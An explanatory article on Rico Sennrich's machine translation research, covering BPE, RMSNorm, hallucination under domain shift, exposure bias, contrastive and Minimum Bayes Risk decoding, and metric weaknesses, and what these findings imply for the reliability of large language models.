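# What Rico Sennrich's Machine Translation Research Implies About Language Model Reliability

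## Sennrich's work and the reliability problem it studies

Rico Sennrich is a computational linguist at the University of Zurich who works mainly on machine translation. He and various co-authors have studied a fault that chatbot users will recognise, in which neural translation systems produce fluent output that has little or nothing to do with the input. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are networks that learn from very large text collections to predict the next piece of text. LLMs generate text in much the same way as the translation systems do, so the translation studies may have implications for LLMs too. Sennrich has published no general theory of language model reliability, and any account of these implications has to distinguish between his joint findings, other people's results on LLMs, and inference.

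Sennrich went to the University of Edinburgh in 2013 on a Swiss research fellowship, became a lecturer there in 2017 and took up a professorship in Zurich in 2019, according to the University of Zurich's page *Rico Sennrich*. His current home page, which has the same title, adds that he has been an associate professor since February 2026. Many LLMs contain two of his contributions. One is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a 1994 compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* to split rare words into smaller, more frequent pieces. This lets a network with a fixed vocabulary process and produce words that were not in its training data. The other is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range by dividing them by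 their root mean square, without first subtracting the mean as the older LayerNorm does. Sennrich writes in a 2026 blog post, *10 years of Byte-Pair Encoding Tokenization*, that the vast majority of LLMs still use BPE, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that use RMSNorm. The Association for Computational Linguistics, ACL (2026), gave the BPE paper one of its Test-of-Time awards.

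Neither component has much to do with whether a model's output is correct. The argument for applying the translation findings to LLMs depends on how the two kinds of system generate text.

### How the systems write

These networks process text in pieces called tokens. To make them, BPE starts with single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the training text into one new symbol, and repeats this a preset number of times. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, the dictionary contains "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges produce the units "low" and a word-final "er", so the unseen word "lower" is split into "low" and "er".

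Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a network that predicts the target text one token at a time. In the design that the BPE experiments used, an encoder reads the source sentence x and turns each of its tokens into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. A decoder then writes the translation y. At every step it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary from its own internal state, the token it has just written, and a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, in which the weights express how much each source token counts at that moment. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

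p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

The network produces only these probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding uses them to choose an output. Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step (twelve in the BPE experiments) and discards the rest.

Without x, the formula is an ordinary language model, which rates how likely a sentence is in the target language. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, likewise describe NMT as a language model of the target language conditioned on a representation of the source. As a consequence, they point out, an NMT decoder, unlike older statistical systems, has no explicit mechanism that makes it cover the source sentence. Its weights over the source tokens add up to one at each step, but no particular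 token has to receive weight at any step. The decoder can therefore skip a clause or ignore the whole sentence, and only the learned probabilities make this unlikely. If the source sentence is unlike anything in the training data, those probabilities may offer little protection, and the decoder can produce text that is likely in the target language regardless of the source.

Sennrich had met a milder form of this in the spring of 2015, when he read the output of an early NMT system from Montreal. He recalls in the blog post that the system correctly put the verb at the end of a German subordinate clause, where a phrase-based system had left it out. But it often dropped parts of compounds. A "reception centre" for refugees became "Rezeption", which in German suggests a hotel desk, and the article before the noun had the wrong gender. BPE addressed the dropped compound parts, which resulted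 from the limited vocabulary. But the systems that Müller and colleagues tested four years later used BPE and still produced text unrelated to the source, so the wider problem remained.

An LLM answering a prompt computes the same kind of product, with the prompt in place of x. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the last step for the Qwen-2.5 models. The final internal vectors pass through RMSNorm, a matrix converts them into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Here too, nothing in the computation requires the answer to use everything in the prompt.

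LLMs differ from these translation systems in ways that limit the comparison. Most LLMs have no separate encoder, so the prompt and answer form one continuous sequence. They learn from far more text on far more subjects than any of the translation systems in these studies, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions. An LLM's output may therefore become disconnected from its input under different conditions than a translation system's, even if both lack the same thing.

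### Fluent and wrong

Müller and colleagues trained a German-to-English system on about 1.1 million sentence pairs of medical text and then gave it sentences from other fields. It translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a cross-reference to a section 5.2. The output is good English typical of drug documentation, but nothing in it corresponds to the German.

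Translation researchers rate such output on fluency, which is how well a text reads, and adequacy, which is how fully and correctly it conveys the source. The pharmacokinetics sentence is at the top of the fluency scale and the bottom of the adequacy scale. Müller and colleagues had their annotator grade fluency from the translation alone, and adequacy from the translation next to its source. The sample was 100 sentence pairs per domain, with human translations mixed in as a control, and the annotator did not know which system had produced each translation.

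In the translation studies, a hallucination is output that is at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the source. The count was slightly broader because it included every translation that the annotator judged inadequate and at least partly fluent, and an inadequate translation can still be related to the source. By this count, about a third of the neural translations outside the medical domain were hallucinations, compared with 2% inside it. The paper calls the evaluation small, and its main author made all the judgements, but the gap is far too wide for a few doubtful judgements to explain.

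The experiment varied one cause, domain shift, which is a difference between the kind of text a model learned from and the kind it receives in use. The shift was severe, from medicine to law, software, film subtitles and the Koran. A company that deploys a translation system would normally try to avoid this by adding suitable training data. Müller and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible, because the builders may not know what users will submit, and because a small language such as Romansh, with some 40,000 native speakers, has training data for only a few domains.

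Grading by hand is slow, so most comparisons between systems rely on an automatic metric, a program that scores translations. BLEU, the metric in this experiment, counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Outside the medical domain, the neural system averaged 11.7 BLEU and a statistical system 11.8, but the annotator graded the statistical output as more adequate and the neural output as more fluent. A user who can't read German could much more easily notice a clumsy sentence than one with invented content, and the BLEU score doesn't show which kind of failure to expect.

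### Faithfulness and factuality

In discussions of LLMs, "hallucination" has a broader meaning and often covers any confident falsehood. Output is faithful if it agrees with the text supplied, and factual if it agrees with the world. The sentence about renal impairment may well be true of some drug, but it still fails as a translation. A perfect translation of a false sentence is faithful but not factual.

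Translation research is almost entirely about faithfulness, and having the source text makes this much easier to study. Anyone who reads both languages can compare the output with the source and see what is missing or made up. The same check is possible when a user asks an LLM to translate a letter, summarise a report or answer from a document. It is not possible when an LLM answers a question from memory, meaning from what its parameters retain from training, because there is no supplied text to compare the answer with. The training data can't fill that role because it is too large to read and full of contradictions, and an answer could match a passage in it exactly and still be false.

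This limits every comparison between the two fields. A finding about why translations depart from their source applies fairly directly to summaries that depart from theirs. It applies only by analogy when an LLM invents a date or court case. The analogy may be a good one, but it needs evidence from LLMs themselves.

### What Sennrich has said about chatbots

Sennrich made his fullest public remarks on the subject in *Like a Swiss army knife*, a 2023 UZH Magazine interview in which Nickl and Stöcklin also spoke with the linguist Noah Bubenhofer and the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock. Sennrich compared generative models to a Swiss army knife because people can ask them for facts or have them modify and translate texts. Those two uses correspond roughly to factuality and faithfulness, though he did not put it that way.

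Sennrich said that when ChatGPT is asked about a subject for which it lacks training data, it usually does not admit ignorance "but instead merrily invents an answer". This resembles the case of a medical translation system given everyday German. But he made the remark in an interview, gave no figures, and was describing ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

He also saw "a danger in comparing machines with humans", because machines do some things very well and are "astoundingly bad at other things". This is perhaps his most useful remark for understanding reliability, because people tend to infer competence from good prose. That is a fair rule of thumb with human writers, but the translation experiments show that it fails for some systems.

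In a 2023 conversation, quoted here in translation, Sennrich agreed that there was a lot of marketing and hype. He said that language models had existed since the 1950s and neural ones for roughly 20 years, and that researchers understood quite well how they learn and knew that "they cannot somehow become autonomous". "Autonomous" could mean that a system forms its own purposes, or only that it carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. LLMs have since become autonomous in the second sense. Developers now run them as agents that work through long software tasks with little supervision. This is evidence against his claim if he meant the second sense, but it doesn't settle whether such systems have purposes of their own.

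No later public statement by Sennrich on autonomy is known. His 2026 blog post is about tokenization and research practice. In the University of Zurich's *Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) Honours UZH Professor* (2026), he is pleased that ideas from machine translation have become "part of the foundations of today's AI systems", which is a comment on the systems' components rather than their autonomy. His research has meanwhile moved closer to LLMs. His University of Zurich publication list includes joint papers from 2025 on translating whole documents with LLMs and on detecting hallucinations.

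### Three kinds of evidence

Sennrich's relevant joint papers differ in what they vary, and so in what they can establish. Training experiments change how a network learns, while model analysis examines what happens inside it afterwards. Such work can help identify causes. If a different training method lowers the hallucination rate while the data and architecture stay the same, then the usual method contributed to the hallucinations. However, these networks are translation systems much smaller than current LLMs, and an effect found in them may shrink or vanish at another scale.

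Decoding experiments change only the procedure that picks an output, not the trained network. If hallucinations become rarer, the network had already assigned some probability to a better translation, and the old procedure didn't pick it. These experiments can't show why the network also gave the bad translation such a high probability. They are easy to repeat on an LLM, however, because they require no training.

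Evaluation studies examine how output quality is measured, including who rates the output, how much of the text the raters see, and which errors a metric misses. They can show whether a reported success is credible, as with the disputed claims that machine translation had reached human parity, without assuming that a translation system and an LLM work alike internally. They don't explain why hallucinations occur. Similarly, Sennrich advises his students to look at the raw inputs and outputs as well as the metrics.

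## Training experiments: why fluent output loses touch with the source

The neural system that Müller and colleagues trained on medical text scored 61.5 BLEU on new medical sentences, about three points more than a statistical system trained on the same data (58.4). Outside medicine, the two systems had almost the same average score (11.7 and 11.8), but the annotator judged 35% of the neural translations to be hallucinations and only 4% of the statistical ones.

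Müller and colleagues also trained systems on all five domains together, to check whether the other domains were harder to translate. The neural average on the four non-medical domains rose to 35.4 BLEU, which suggests that much of the drop came from missing training data. Unknown words explain only part of the drop. With medical training alone, the neural system scored 1.1 on Koran verses and 3.4 on subtitles, but 17.1 on software text, which had the largest share of words absent from the medical data (20%).

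The single annotator also marked 2% of the human reference translations as hallucinations, the same rate as for the neural system on medical text.

Müller and colleagues tested three remedies and graded the translations by hand. Varying how words split into subwords during training left 37% of translations hallucinated, and training a second network on the first one's translations left 33%. Reconstruction, which penalizes the network during training when it can't recover the source sentence from its own translation, did best at 29%. That is six points below the 35% without a remedy, but with about 400 graded sentences per system, chance could account for the drop. The gain in adequacy also came with a loss of fluency.

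In one of their examples, the German source text gives production in Turkey as 1.3% of Chinese production. The baseline system translated this as "the production in slkei is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug makers use these cells, so "hamster" is a likely word after "Chinese" in medical text. The reconstruction system also garbled Turkey, as "thekei", but got the Chinese production right.

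### Exposure bias and Minimum Risk Training

In the hamster sentence, the words already written seem to have influenced the next word more than the source did. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) tested whether ordinary training encourages this.

In ordinary training, the network receives a source sentence x and a human translation y. At every position it predicts the next token from the correct preceding ones. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

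L(θ) = Σ Σ −log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x; θ)

The outer sum covers all sentence pairs, and the inner sum covers all positions t in the translation. In use, the network has no human translation to continue from, so it continues from its own tokens, some of which may be wrong. This mismatch with training is called exposure bias. A network trained only on correct preceding text may rely on that text too heavily, so one early mistake can lead to others.

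Minimum Risk Training (MRT) avoids the mismatch because the network writes whole translations during training. It minimises the expected error, or risk:

R(θ) = Σ Σ p(ỹ | x; θ) × Δ(ỹ, y)

The outer sum again covers all sentence pairs. The inner sum covers a few candidate translations ỹ that the network samples (four in this experiment), with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Δ measures how far a candidate is from the human translation, here as one minus its BLEU score. Suppose there are two candidates, one with probability 0.7 and error 0.9, and a better one with probability 0.3 and error 0.4. The risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, and training lowers it by moving probability to the better candidate.

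Wang and Sennrich took systems trained the ordinary way on medical data and trained them further with MRT. BLEU barely changed on medical text, from 58.9 to 58.8. Outside medicine, it rose from 11.2 to 12.0, and hallucinations fell from 33% to 26%. Two native German speakers graded 500 out-of-domain translations per system, and the reduction in hallucinations was statistically significant. The graders agreed on adequacy in 82% of cases and on fluency in 66%, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the change.

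The ordinary system translated "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", a Koran verse that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, as "Do not drive or use machines". "Do not" matches the German "nicht", but the rest is a stock warning from medicine leaflets. The MRT system wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", which is also a bad translation, but a reader would notice that something had gone wrong.

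But MRT both trains the network on its own output and scores whole sentences instead of single tokens. Either change could have lowered the hallucination rate, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that exposure bias was responsible. The probabilities give more direct evidence.

### Why a wider search makes hallucinations more common

Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the network gave to correct English translations of out-of-domain German sentences with those it gave to unrelated English medical sentences of the same lengths, chosen at random. After ordinary training, the network gave the correct translations a clearly higher probability only at the first few tokens. At later tokens, it gave the unrelated sentences about the same probability, or possibly a higher one.

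A hallucination that gets past the first few tokens therefore pays little or no further penalty. An invented example shows what can follow. Suppose the first token of a correct translation has probability 0.40 and every later token 0.30, while a hallucination starts at 0.05 and continues at 0.35. After n later tokens the two probabilities are

correct: 0.40 × 0.30ⁿ  hallucination: 0.05 × 0.35ⁿ

The correct translation starts eight times as probable as the hallucination, but each later token multiplies the hallucination's relative probability by 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17. After 13 later tokens, that probability has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (using the unrounded ratio), so the hallucination is still slightly less probable. After 14, the factor is about 8.7 and the hallucination is more probable.

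It can only overtake if the search has kept it that long. With a beam size of 1, decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it would choose the token with probability 0.40 and never start the hallucination. A beam of 50 keeps many more unlikely beginnings. The measured rates outside the medical domain fit this account:

| Beam size | Ordinary training: hallucinations (BLEU) | With MRT: hallucinations (BLEU) |
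|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% (10.6) | 24% (11.3) |
| 4 | 33% (11.2) | 26% (12.0) |
| 50 | 39% (9.4) | 32% (10.9) |

The figures for beam sizes 1 and 50 come from 200 translations per system. As beam size rose from 1 to 4, BLEU improved but hallucinations became more common, so a developer who tuned the beam by BLEU alone would have chosen a setting that produces more hallucinations.

A wider search finds output to which the network assigns a higher probability, so the fault is in the probabilities rather than the search. Minimum risk training widened the probability gap between correct and random sentences at later tokens. On medical input, the ordinary system had the same small gap later in the sentence, but it gave the correct translation so much more probability at the start that hallucinations rarely survived. A system can therefore have exposure bias and still look reliable on familiar text.

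### Measuring how much the source contributes

Probabilities show that the network barely distinguishes right from wrong output, but not which part of its input it relies on. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this with layerwise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the token that the network rates highest and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each one raised the result, and the total stays constant. In the end every source token and every token already written has a share of the prediction. For each position t,

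Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(target) = 1

where "target" means the translation so far. At the first token nothing precedes it, so the source share is 1.

Voita and colleagues trained English-to-French systems on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. They plotted the shares as curves and drew conclusions about whether they rose or fell, not about particular percentages. The source share fell as the translation grew longer. Systems with more training data generally drew more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens.

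They then replaced the beginning of the translation with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. Even one wrong token caused a large drop in the source share at every later position. The MRT system kept the highest source share in this test. A simpler technique, which replaced 10% of the translation's tokens with random ones during training, also raised the source share. This result is easier to interpret because MRT changes two things at once, while the simpler technique keeps the ordinary token-by-token objective and only makes the preceding text less trustworthy.

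A weakness of the method is that Voita and colleagues counted only inputs that raise a score. It can also count inputs that lower one, but they left these out after inspecting early results and finding the patterns unreasonable. They also did not check whether a low source share identifies actual hallucinations. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) checked this and found that the balance between source and target was a weaker signal than the pattern within the source share. In hallucinations, a few source tokens supplied most of the contribution, and the pattern barely changed from one step to the next. Concentration on a few source tokens can therefore mean either that the network has found the right word or that it is stuck on an irrelevant one.

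### Rival explanations for LLMs

These findings may apply to LLMs because, in the first stage of training, an LLM also learns to predict each token from correct preceding text. The same mismatch therefore arises when it writes an answer. If its reliance on the prompt also declines as the answer grows, long answers should be more likely than short ones to depart from the supplied text.

The argument is weaker for language models that are later trained with reinforcement learning, as they often are. In this training, the model writes whole answers, and the higher-scoring ones are made more likely. This resembles minimum risk training (MRT), so it should also reduce exposure bias. But MRT rewarded overlap with a correct translation, while the scoring of a chatbot's answers may reward something other than faithfulness.

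There is also evidence that exposure bias matters little for language models. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either genuine article text or text it had written itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of its own text should be clearly worse, and the gap should widen as that text gets longer. Human raters found a difference of only about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text, and neither difference clearly grew as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Even when He and colleagues shuffled the words of the preceding text, the model's output improved again as it went on writing.

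These results conflict with the translation experiments less than they seem to. He et al. tested their model on the same kind of text it was trained on, and in the translation experiments MRT also made almost no difference to quality on such text. More importantly, their model had no source text to be faithful to, so it could recover by returning to sensible English, which a hallucinating translation system also produces. The experiment is good evidence that errors don't always accumulate, but little evidence about whether an LLM stays faithful to a document in its prompt. The model was also far smaller than current LLMs.

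Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on predicting one token at a time. They treat the question as one of classification and ask how well a model's probabilities can separate valid statements from plausible errors. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and |E| the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and ordinary training tends to make it small. For a birthday, V contains the right date and "I don't know", and E contains 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is only about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of cases, its error rate will be at least about 19% minus δ. They derive a more concrete estimate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the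 training data appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

Their second argument is about later training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

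This explains an invented birthday better than exposure bias does, because the model lacks the fact from the start. It fits an unfaithful translation less well, since the source is in the prompt. The two accounts overlap because Kalai and colleagues list prompts that differ from the training data as a cause of error, and Müller and colleagues studied this domain shift. The point Kalai and colleagues make about scoring may also apply to MRT. If the system output a statement that it couldn't translate a sentence, the statement would share no words with the reference and get a BLEU score near zero, no better than a hallucination. So MRT makes guesses more faithful but doesn't reward abstaining.

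### LLMs as translators

Translation by LLMs is the closest available test, because the task is the same and the output can be checked against the source. Wu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tianjin University built a hallucination benchmark in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025). They had four commercial LLMs translate about 4 million English texts into 11 widely used languages. Three LLM judges flagged suspect translations, and professional linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations. When 17 LLMs translated the source texts of those hallucinations, most had hallucination rates between 33% and 58%, and one small model reached 84%.

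The benchmark's sources were chosen because they had already caused hallucinations, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. In the full collection, the rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and then rose with length. The rise would be expected if models rely more on the text they have already written as it gets longer, but that doesn't explain the peak for very short texts. The ranking of models is also open to doubt, because two of the three LLMs with the lowest rates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were among the judges.

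Wu and colleagues use a broader definition of hallucination that includes repetition, untranslated text and off-target translation (output in the wrong language). Off-target output made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations, while added content made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's. In one example, the speaker in the English source "got" a television box, and the Chinese translation adds that they bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The rest of the sentence is correct, so the error is much harder to spot than a mention of renal impairment in a film subtitle.

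Other LLM errors reverse the meaning while staying on topic. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025), which presents a family of LLM-based translation models, includes a Chinese sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. The model's English version describes mice that "have never had diabetes but were given the disease". This would not be a hallucination as the earlier studies define it, because the output is clearly related to the source, but it could badly mislead a medical reader.

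Wu and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning can make off-target output worse. They point to DeepSeek-R1, which had an extreme failure rate for Vietnamese, whereas its base model, DeepSeek-V3, had trouble with Arabic. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two models and a set of deliberately difficult sentences. But if they are right, training a model on its own output isn't enough to make it more faithful, and the result also depends on what the reward measures.

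All 17 models date from September 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark covers only languages with plenty of training data. Romansh is a harder case. In 2020, Müller and colleagues trained a German-to-Romansh system on 100,000 sentence pairs from law and press releases. It scored 52.5 BLEU on legal text and 18.9 on blog posts. Minimum risk training only raised Wang and Sennrich's score on the same blog posts from 18.0 to 18.7.

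*Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter, and Vallader* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2025), which Sennrich co-wrote, tested LLMs and translation systems on news, literature, social media and speech. The benchmark covers five regional varieties of Romansh and Rumantsch Grischun, the common written standard. Its main metric is chrF, which counts shared character sequences, so the scores aren't comparable with the BLEU scores of 2020. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.0 from German into Rumantsch Grischun. Social media posts were only slightly harder than news, with no collapse like the earlier one on blog posts. That doesn't prove that LLMs cope with domain shift, because their training data may include similar posts.

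Translation into the smaller varieties was much worse. Gemini scored only 43.7 when translating from German into Sutsilvan, which had at least 1,000 speakers in 2000, but 68.5 in the opposite direction. Its Sutsilvan output was also closer to the human translation into Rumantsch Grischun (56.7) than to the human translation into Sutsilvan. Genuine Sutsilvan scores only 48.3 against the same Rumantsch Grischun text, so the model was drifting towards the variety with more written material. Vamvas and colleagues did not count hallucinations, and a translation in the wrong variety may still convey the source correctly. But the medical system's output also moved towards the text that was common in its training data.

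## Decoding experiments: fewer hallucinations, and metrics that can be gamed

After the first few tokens, the medical translation system gave sentences unrelated to the source about the same probability as correct translations. *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi, 2023) used this weakness to suppress such sentences. If a sentence is unrelated to its source, its probability should hardly change when the network receives a different source.

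Source-contrastive decoding makes this comparison at every step. The network computes the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the true source x and once with a source x′ picked at random from the rest of the document. The token's score is

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) − λ × p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x′)

Beam search then looks for the translation that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these scores. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Sennrich and colleagues used 0.7.

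Suppose a generic token has probability 0.30 with the true source and 0.28 with the random one. Its score is 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.104. A token that depends on the source, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.02, would score 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.236. Ordinary decoding would rank the generic token first, but the contrastive score favors the source-specific one.

The language-contrastive variant aims to reduce off-target translation. Multilingual systems usually receive a special token that names the target language. The contrasting input keeps the true source sentence and changes only this token, to English or to the source language, because off-target output is most often in one of those two. The contrasting input had a weight of only 0.1.

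### What the contrast fixed and what it cost

Sennrich and colleagues tested both methods on two multilingual translation systems, M2M-100 (418 million parameters) and SMaLL-100. They covered 57 translation directions, most of them between languages with little training data. As a rough measure of hallucinations, they counted translations that scored below 10 out of 100 on chrF2. They separately counted translations that repeated the same phrase over and over.

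| Measure | System | Ordinary decoding | Source contrast | Source and language contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF2 below 10 | M2M-100 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| | SMaLL-100 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Repetitive output | M2M-100 | 9.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| | SMaLL-100 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Outputs wrongly in English (of 57,684) | M2M-100 | 260 | 375 | 88 |
| | SMaLL-100 | 54 | 78 | 16 |
| Average chrF2, high-resource directions | M2M-100 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
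| | SMaLL-100 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 62.0 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the low-resource directions. Between English and German or French, almost no output scored below 10 to begin with, so the contrast had little to fix and slightly lowered quality.

The source contrast alone also produced more English output. When M2M-100 translated from Asturian into Zulu, the share of English output rose from 5.5% to 9.9% with the source contrast and fell to 2.7% when the language contrast was added. A possible reason for the increase is that an English translation depends on the source sentence as much as a Zulu one does, so contrasting with a random source does not penalise it.

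The low-score count can't distinguish hallucinations from off-target output, and no human graded the translations. The improvement barely showed in BLEU, which rose by an average of 0.2 points for M2M-100 and 0.3 for SMaLL-100. Sennrich and colleagues noticed that hallucinations tend to be too long. BLEU penalises a set of translations for being too short overall, so a few overlong hallucinations can raise the score.

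They also tried the language contrast on an LLM, Llama 2 Chat, which often answered in English when asked to translate from English into German. The contrasting prompt asked it to "translate" into English. Off-target output generally became rarer as λ rose. Quality improved slightly up to a λ of about 0.5 and fell below the starting level at 0.9. This experiment didn't use the source contrast, so it provides no evidence about hallucinations in LLMs.

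In principle, the source contrast could also work for an LLM that summarises a document, with another document as the contrast. It would probably remove generic filler more easily than errors tied to the input. The Tmall purchase added in the Chinese translation is such an error, because a shopping site is more likely given a sentence about getting a television box than given a random sentence. An invented court case may likewise depend heavily on the user's question.

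### Choosing the translation that the others agree with

Beam search looks for the single most probable output, which can be a poor choice even when the network has learned a lot about the right answer. Suppose a hallucination has probability 0.05 and twenty correct wordings have 0.03 each. The hallucination is the most probable sentence, although the correct wordings have a combined probability of 0.60.

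Minimum Bayes Risk (MBR) decoding takes advantage of this. It samples a pool of translations by drawing each token at random according to the network's probabilities. It then compares every translation in the pool with all the others, using an automatic metric as the measure of similarity, and outputs the one with the highest average. For a pool of n translations s₁ to sₙ and a metric u,

score(sᵢ) = (1/n) × Σⱼ u(sᵢ, sⱼ)

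A pool might contain three correct translations and one hallucination. Suppose the correct ones score 0.8 against each other, the hallucination scores 0.1 against each of them, and every sentence scores 1 against itself. Each correct translation then averages (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1)/4 = 0.675, and the hallucination averages 0.325. Adding a second, different hallucination wouldn't raise the first one's average, because the two have little in common.

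Müller and Sennrich tested this in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), using the medical data from the earlier domain-shift study. With up to 100 samples per sentence, MBR produced fewer hallucinations than beam search and scored higher in two of the four unfamiliar domains. On familiar text, it came close to beam search but didn't beat it. Quality rose steadily as the number of samples grew, whereas a very wide beam had made hallucinations more common.

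Müller and Sennrich also corrupted the training data by replacing some translations with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, around half of the beam search output was copied, compared with less than 10% of the MBR output. They acknowledge that the test is artificial, because developers can easily remove such copies. But it shows that a fault usually blamed on the model or its training can come partly from decoding, which qualifies the conclusion from the beam-size experiments.

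MBR also inherited the biases of its metric. BLEU tends to reward short sentences, and MBR with BLEU produced translations that were too short. Its translations from Danish into Esperanto averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 11.9 for the human translations. With chrF2, which gives more weight to covering everything in the reference, the average was 12.5. MBR also overused common words, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a translation containing it matches fewer of the other samples.

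### Agreement between an LLM's answers

The same idea can be used to detect errors rather than choose an output. *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) describes the University of Zurich's entry in a competition to mark the hallucinated parts of LLM answers to questions. The task had no source text, so it concerned factuality.

The system has the same LLM answer the question again at least 30 times. For each token in the original answer, it finds the most similar token in each new answer and takes the median of the similarity scores. A token counts as hallucinated if its median falls below a threshold, and each word gets the majority label of its tokens. A second version takes the new answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini.

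The main score measured overlap with human annotations, calculated as the amount of text that both the system and the annotators marked divided by the amount that either marked. Over the ten languages with calibration data, measuring agreement with the model's own answers scored 40.9% on average, and measuring agreement with GPT-4o-mini's answers scored 46.9%. Marking every answer as entirely hallucinated already scored 37.5%. The best average, 51.7%, came from a simpler approach in which GPT-4o-mini produced five possible answers and then picked out the false passages.

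The agreement method beat the prompt in French and Finnish. Checking a model against itself often did too for models with more than 8 billion parameters, but Wastl and colleagues warn that the samples for individual models are small and uneven. In the four languages without calibration data, self-agreement scored 28.1%, barely above the 26.9% for marking everything.

Agreement can also make a false answer look reliable if an LLM keeps repeating it. MBR has the same problem. If the imagined pool contained three correct translations and three near-identical hallucinations that score 0.9 against each other, a hallucination would average 0.52 and a correct translation 0.48, so MBR would choose a hallucination. Another model's answers can expose such an error, unless that model makes the same mistake.

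### Searching for a metric's blind spots

Because MBR picks translations that its metric scores highly, it can also expose errors that the metric fails to penalize. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR to study COMET, a neural metric that is trained on human ratings and agrees with people better than BLEU does. They translated about 2,000 news sentences between English and German, drawing 100 samples per sentence, and compared the translations that different metrics selected.

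In one German sentence, a musician called Green left a band in 1970, but MBR with COMET chose a translation with the year 1980. In another example, it chose a translation that misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene". It made such choices even when most of the samples had the right number or name, so the network wasn't simply repeating an error.

Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number mismatches by hand, since "3 pm" and "15:00" can both be correct. They found genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers when selecting translations with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, a variant of chrF. The error rate was 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed error annotations. Beam search produced the fewest number mismatches overall, so switching a system from beam search to MBR with COMET could have introduced errors that COMET scores wouldn't show.

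They then measured the weakness directly by making small changes to correct human translations. On average, the 2020 version of COMET deducted 0.037 points for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.232 for a changed ordinary noun. It deducted more than 1.2 points for an unrelated sentence. COMET therefore penalised an outright hallucination heavily but a wrong digit only slightly, even though a wrong digit may matter far more to a reader than a misspelt noun. The pattern remained when they used human translations instead of samples for comparison, so MBR wasn't the cause.

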